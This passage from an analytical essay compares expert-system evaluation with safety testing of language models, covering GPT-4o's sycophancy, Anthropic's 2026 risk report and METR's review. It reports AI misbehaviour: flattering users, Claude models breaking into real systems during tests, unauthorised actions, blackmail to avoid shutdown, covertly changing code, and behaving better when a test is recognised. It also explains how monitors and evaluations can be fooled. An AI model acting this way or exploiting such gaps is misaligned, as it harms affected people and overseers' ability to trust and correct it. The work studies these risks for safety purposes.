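The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how it used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

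The cooling rule in the XCON example had the same kind of effect, but an engineer could fix it by editing one condition. OpenAI could not remove the flattery from the trained model this way. The new system prompt reduced the problem, but to eliminate it the company went back to the older model and lost whatever else the update had improved.

OpenAI had run several kinds of check before the release:

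| Check | What it showed about the update |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets for maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| A trial with a small number of ChatGPT users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly concerned harm by malicious users, a different problem |
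| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The measurements were favourable, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The missing test is surprising because OpenAI already knew about the risk. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its release process. If OpenAI had traced each requirement in the Model Spec to a release test, as SAIC's testers traced requirements to rules, it would have found that the one on sycophancy had no test.

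The trial with users could not fill this gap. A user who describes an angry plan and is praised for it may well press the thumbs-up button, so the trial would count a harmful answer as a success. Companies had dropped many expert systems because users did not accept them, but with GPT-4o, user approval helped cause the bad behaviour in training and then helped persuade OpenAI to release the model.

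In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the trial with users looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to describe each update's known limitations.

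A new test for sycophancy works like a failed case that a developer adds to the library. It should catch the same problem if it returns, but it does not help with bad behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. The promise to act on testers' doubts could help with that too, but it is harder to keep, because a vague feeling that something is off will often be a false alarm, and delaying a popular update has drawbacks.

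Developers also need to adapt the library for language models. XCON's answer to an old order was a list of parts, so a computer could find every difference. A language model's answer to an old question will usually be worded differently after an update, and most of the differences are harmless. Developers have to decide which properties to compare, such as whether the model agrees with a false statement or encourages a reckless plan. A rerun of old conversations in April 2025 would have exposed the model's sycophancy only if someone had scored the new answers for it or read enough of them to notice.

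### Which losses better testing could have prevented

Most of the reasons in Gill's survey concern events after release, so better tests of the programs' answers would have made little difference. Other kinds of test could have given some warning.

| Reason for the loss | What could have given warning before release |
|---|---|
| Users did not accept the system | A trial with the intended users in their normal work |
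| Equipment broke down, as on the *Carl Vinson* | A long trial under real conditions |
| Developers left or the handover failed | Having someone who did not build the program make changes to it |
| The company's priorities changed | Probably nothing |
| The model flattered its users | A test for flattery, or a delay while testers investigated their doubts |

The GPT-4o release was the most preventable of these losses. OpenAI had a written requirement, some of its testers suspected a problem, and it could have delayed the release. A few days of testing with questions designed to get the model to agree with bad ideas might have been enough to reveal the behaviour, since it was obvious to the company within two days of the full release.

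User acceptance is the next most promising. The Navy's cruise was the kind of field trial MYCIN's builders wanted before general release. It exposed the unreliable equipment and the unsuitable framework while the system was still on one ship. Such a trial has to include people who avoid the program, because they know best why they avoid it. It also has to last until the novelty wears off.

A company could test the handover as well. Before release, it could give the documentation to a programmer who hadn't worked on the project, ask for ten realistic changes, such as a new drug or a new type of pump, and measure how long each change took and how many answers in the library went wrong. This would show how much the program depended on its original developers. The company would need to repeat the test as the knowledge base grew, since XCON was much easier to change at 750 rules than at 6,200.

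Testing cannot predict whether a new manager will cut the maintenance budget. The owner of a program in a safety role can at least decide before release who must keep its knowledge current, how often they must confirm that they have done so, and who will switch the program off if the updates stop.

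## Testing a general model for misalignment in 2026

An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users do not want. GPT-4o's flattery was a mild case. Developers now also test for the more serious risk that a model working on its own inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or mislead the people who supervise it. They also have to consider whether a model behaves well only during tests, a problem that testers of expert systems never faced, even though those systems could give dangerous advice.

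In August 2026 Anthropic published an argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of that argument in October. It leaned towards the same conclusion but thought the evidence for it was weak.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July. The section on misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could hide flaws in code or corrupt training data to help a later misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also undermine other AI developers or the decisions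 of major governments.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that its staff have already seen. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it affects the model in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × chance that nothing stops it

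The total is the sum of these three products, plus an allowance for routes nobody has thought of and for deliberately planted misalignment. Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Assessments of what the models can do without oversight noticing |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The bad behaviour seen so far looked like excessive eagerness to finish a task |
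| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, the training process and an alignment assessment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker forms of the same evidence, and the difficulty of carrying out a catastrophic plan |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring of the models' work inside the company |
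| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same safeguards, with much less confidence |
| 7. The eight routes cover the danger well enough | A separate assessment of each route |
| 8. The risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | The difficulty of planting it unnoticed, and a lack of motive |

Claim 1 matters most. Anthropic defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine how people evaluate and control it. Finding no sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none if the models lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, examined some of the abilities involved, including reasoning in ways people cannot read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

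Claim 3 has four lines of support. First, Anthropic had not found severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, trained in similar ways. Second, its researchers had deliberately trained some models to misbehave, and the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic thought misalignment on that scale was unlikely to arise without such training, although a recent hacking incident had made it less sure. Third, Anthropic thought it somewhat unlikely that these models' particular training had produced unnoticed misalignment. Fourth, the alignment assessment, a large collection of behavioural tests and other checks, had found none.

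Anthropic judges that each of these four lines on its own makes misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". That step is sound if the lines are independent. But the first, third and fourth all assume that staff would have noticed a misaligned model, so all three would fail if Claim 1 were wrong. Claim 6 offers little protection in that case, because Anthropic is not confident that it could stop a model that was misaligned everywhere and hid it well.

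The argument about safeguards is a chain too. For harm that people can still reverse, Claim 5 says that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that the staff would then put a stop to it. Suppose a monitor catches only 20 percent of attempts. After ten independent attempts, the chance that it has caught at least one is

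1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or about 89 percent. Repetition makes a mediocre monitor look good. But if the monitor misses one kind of attempt every time, ten attempts of that kind are no easier to catch than one. And the argument does not work at all for harm that nobody can reverse, such as a model escaping to outside computers, where a single success is enough. Anthropic treats those routes separately.

Anthropic lists four limitations: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, they may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Any of these would weaken the evidence for several claims at once. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may help find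 gaps in the reasoning, but it is not independent evidence, since the assessment is about whether to trust Claude.

The misalignment risk rating had risen from "very low" to "low" since February, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the security aspects of the report.

### What a clean assessment is worth

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more general problem with an earlier Anthropic document, the system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety tests.) While reading the card, nostalgebraist kept wondering whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same results. Nostalgebraist did not think Opus 4 was such a model, but based almost none of that confidence on the card's evidence.

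The Leeds program's arithmetic can be used to quantify the objection. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being seriously misaligned before testing, and a well-aligned model passes the assessment 95 percent of the time. If the assessment exposes 90 percent of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. If it exposes only 20 percent of them, a pass lowers the chance to 4.2 percent, and the developer has learned very little. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often an aligned model passes than a misaligned one, not on the number of tests in the assessment.

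Researchers can estimate that only from planted behaviours, as in *AuditBench*, because nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models to test.

### METR's verdict

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

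METR could accept the rating while doubting most of the argument for it, because a model that cannot yet carry out a catastrophic plan is low-risk whether or not it is aligned. But this reason for confidence will not last, since developers are trying to make models more capable. Once models can carry out such a plan, the case will have to rest on the parts of the argument that METR found weakest.

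In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models' automation of R&D was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

METR had also separated the conclusion from the evidence in May, when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's case was a staff survey on how people used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that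 the model had automated any important field of research.

This is a sensible way to reach a best guess but a poor way to decide whether to license something dangerous. If the decisive evidence has to come from a reviewer, the developer has not shown that its own process would detect a problem. Some of METR's evidence in May also came from the model's use after release, too late to inform the decision to release it.

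The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not run the models or inspect the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes in wording and method, which did not alter the conclusions.

On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). It also gave them company computers and a place to work, and it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. This arrangement is closer to the independent testing that Winn and colleagues wanted for expert systems. It addresses METR's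 lack of access but does not by itself make the tests better at finding misalignment.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits in the usual sense. An auditor checks a claim against a standard, but AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The eight claims are more structured than most, so a critic can at least identify which one fails. But claims that use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" are hard to prove wrong.

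### Four break-ins during tests

Events in the summer of 2026 tested two of Anthropic's claims in practice. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner built all four evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the environment connected to the open internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is normal for such tests.

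Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

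The wider scan suggests that such incidents were rare, but it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would detect a new kind, because its staff already knew about all four incidents when they designed the scan. Even if the four had been a random sample, finding all of them would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47 percent, by the formula for clean test records. The first search had missed one of the four, and the gap came to light because someone outside the company was going to look.

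In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a security failure and two alignment problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The first alignment problem was motivated reasoning, which here means finding reasons to believe whatever lets the task continue, and the second was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

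A fifth incident is harder to blame on a configuration error, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Ten days later, Anthropic published the risk report, which focused on Mythos 5 and one other model and claimed that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of the institute's test by then, and on 9 September it was still only planning to assess them.

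### Models that recognise a test

MYCIN applied the same rules to a case whether it came from a hospital ward or an evaluation. A language model's answer, however, can depend on anything in its input, including signs that the situation is artificial. If the model detects the test from such signs, blinding the judges, as in the meningitis study, does not help.

Researchers measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, in three main ways. The simplest is to show a model records of conversations and ask which ones came from tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92, where guessing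 would score 0.5. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. This is a problem for testing because the most serious forms of misalignment would involve agents.

This shows what a model can do when asked, but not how often it suspects a test while taking one. To estimate that, researchers count how often the model remarks that it may be in a test. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported such remarks in about 13 percent of transcripts from its automatic auditing program. This figure is probably too low, since a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. The third approach is therefore to look for evaluation awareness in the network's internal activity.

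The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In February 2026, the research company Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment, but the model remarked very often that it was being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model and raised the concern, among others, that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

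Experiments indicate that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning also included more statements that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers reduced these statements and rarer when they encouraged them, so some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers similarly found that suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 increased misbehaviour in some of the tests.

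A model's test scores can improve just because it recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent. If its successor follows the same pattern but recognises 98 percent of tests, they will measure 0.1 percent, a tenfold improvement, even though behaviour in real use has not changed.

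Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four break-ins, Claude's instructions described everything as simulated, and a model that accepts this has less reason to worry about harming anyone. Some of the bad behaviour in artificial scenarios may also come from a model treating them as fiction. Testers therefore cannot correct a score by adding a fixed allowance for evaluation awareness, because they may not know whether the score is too high or too low. The break-ins also show that it is dangerous to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a test. Claude believed it was in a simulation, but the computers it entered were real.

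### Training that fits the test too closely

Developers use tests to decide what to train next, which can make the tests less reliable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a model does badly in scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail someone, its developer can train it on many similar scenarios until it behaves well in them. The model would then get the same test score whether it had learned not to harm people for its own ends or only how to respond to stories about blackmail.

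In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas carried over better. It cut the model's misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although in the test the model itself faced the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

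One plausible explanation is that advising people gives a model practice in weighing reasons, which apply in many situations, whereas narrow examples mostly teach it which response fits which kind of scene. The experiments do not settle this, but they do show that the test score alone was not enough to tell which training had worked more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues could tell only because they also had audits that did not resemble the training.

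A developer can reserve an audit for testing, as the INTERNIST-I team reserved its cases from 1969, but the audit becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a model fails and the developer changes the training until it passes, the audit has become part of development, even if none of its questions appear in the training data. After several such rounds, a pass may mean only that the developer kept the version that happened to do well.

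Anthropic was aware of the problem. In its February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, it stated in a heading that there was "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". The April update on Mythos Preview discussed the problem at greater length, and the August argument for Claim 3 depends partly on the models not having learned to fit the alignment assessment. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra thinks outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

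The same concern applies to a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic's staff and outside researchers read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model can learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz picks out several problems from the August document, including that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot". He also picks out a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring or restrictions. That case bears directly on the assumption in Claim 5 that bad behaviour would mostly happen where someone was watching.

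### Whether the test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. The MYCIN team seldom had difficulty with this, because they wanted to know whether specialists would accept MYCIN's prescriptions and asked specialists directly. "Misalignment", "deception" and "honesty" are more abstract, so a tester has to choose some behaviour to stand for them.

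Some honesty tests ask factual questions and count false answers. But a model can give a false answer because it is mistaken, so these tests partly measure knowledge, and a better-informed model will seem more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first asks a model a neutral question to find out what the model takes to be true. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by giving it the job of defending a company, and counts a lie only when the model's statement contradicts its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

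Scenarios for misalignment are harder to interpret. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in some simulations, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In 2026 they described four more kinds of failure in high-stakes simulations: agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later events, and coached whistleblowers. These failures do not obviously come from one underlying trait. A model that helps with fraud may be too obedient, while one that secretly changes code is acting against the people it works for. Training a model to be less obedient could make it less likely to help with fraud but more likely to change code secretly, and a single misalignment score that added the two together might not show either change.

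*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language with research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. The ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same risks in research on scheming. A model that writes a blackmail letter in a fictional office may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event.

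This criticism has limited relevance to safety, because the person who receives the letter is no better off if the model was continuing a story. Anthropic's first account of the break-ins also shows how tempting the harmless explanation can be. But the explanation does matter for predicting what an agent will do. An agent that was following a story should behave better when the situation is less like fiction, while one that was pursuing a goal should find other ways to reach it when the scenario changes. Testers can check both predictions, which is more useful than arguing about what to call the behaviour.

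Testers can also check whether a test of deception gives a bad score to a model deliberately trained to deceive, and whether two tests of the same trait rank models in a similar order. A score should also predict behaviour outside the test. Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example, would be evidence about the risk of sabotage only if the agents that cheat most were also the most likely to undermine safety research. Anthropic assumes that such a connection is weak when it separates known misalignment from severe hidden misalignment. Testers need evidence before assuming either a strong or a weak connection.

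### What testers can do with a language model

General-purpose models are also easier to test than expert systems in some respects. The judges' time limited the meningitis study to ten cases. Rushby and Crow ran thousands of cases on the backpack program, but each was a short list of switch and thruster settings. A language model can write thousands of detailed scenarios, play the other people in them and grade the results in a day or so. Human readers could not have done Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts.

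Testers can also question a model in plain language, asking why it took an action, what it would have done if the user had been a child, or whether it noticed anything odd about the situation. An expert system could display the rules behind its advice, but it could not answer questions its builders had not provided for. Many language models also write out their reasoning as they work, and researchers found much of their evidence about evaluation awareness in this reasoning. Evaluation awareness would be much harder to study if models recognised tests without ever mentioning it.

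These answers are useful leads, but a tester cannot treat them as equivalent to reading an expert system's knowledge base. A model's account of its reasons is another output of the same network, and training shapes it too. The models in *AuditBench* were trained to deny their hidden behaviours, and they did. A confession is therefore stronger evidence than a denial, although a suggestive question can produce a false confession.

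Using many scenarios does not make up for a flaw they all share. If they all come from the same generator, they may have the same artificial style, and a model that recognises one as a test may recognise them all. Ten thousand such scenarios could measure very precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test, but not how it behaves when it doesn't. METR doubted whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and running them more often would not remove that doubt.

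The most valuable advantage may be that testers can change one thing at a time. They can run the same model on the same scenario hundreds of times, then run it again with a single detail altered, such as whether the message says that the company is real. Nobody could do this with the doctors in the Leeds trials, who remembered their patients and learned from them. Schoen and colleagues used this kind of comparison to show that evaluation awareness had a causal effect on o3's behaviour. With every alignment score, a developer could report the rate of misbehaviour in the ordinary tests and the rate in the same tests after researchers had reduced the model's awareness of being tested. A large gap between the two would be a reason to distrust the first figure, even if it were zero.
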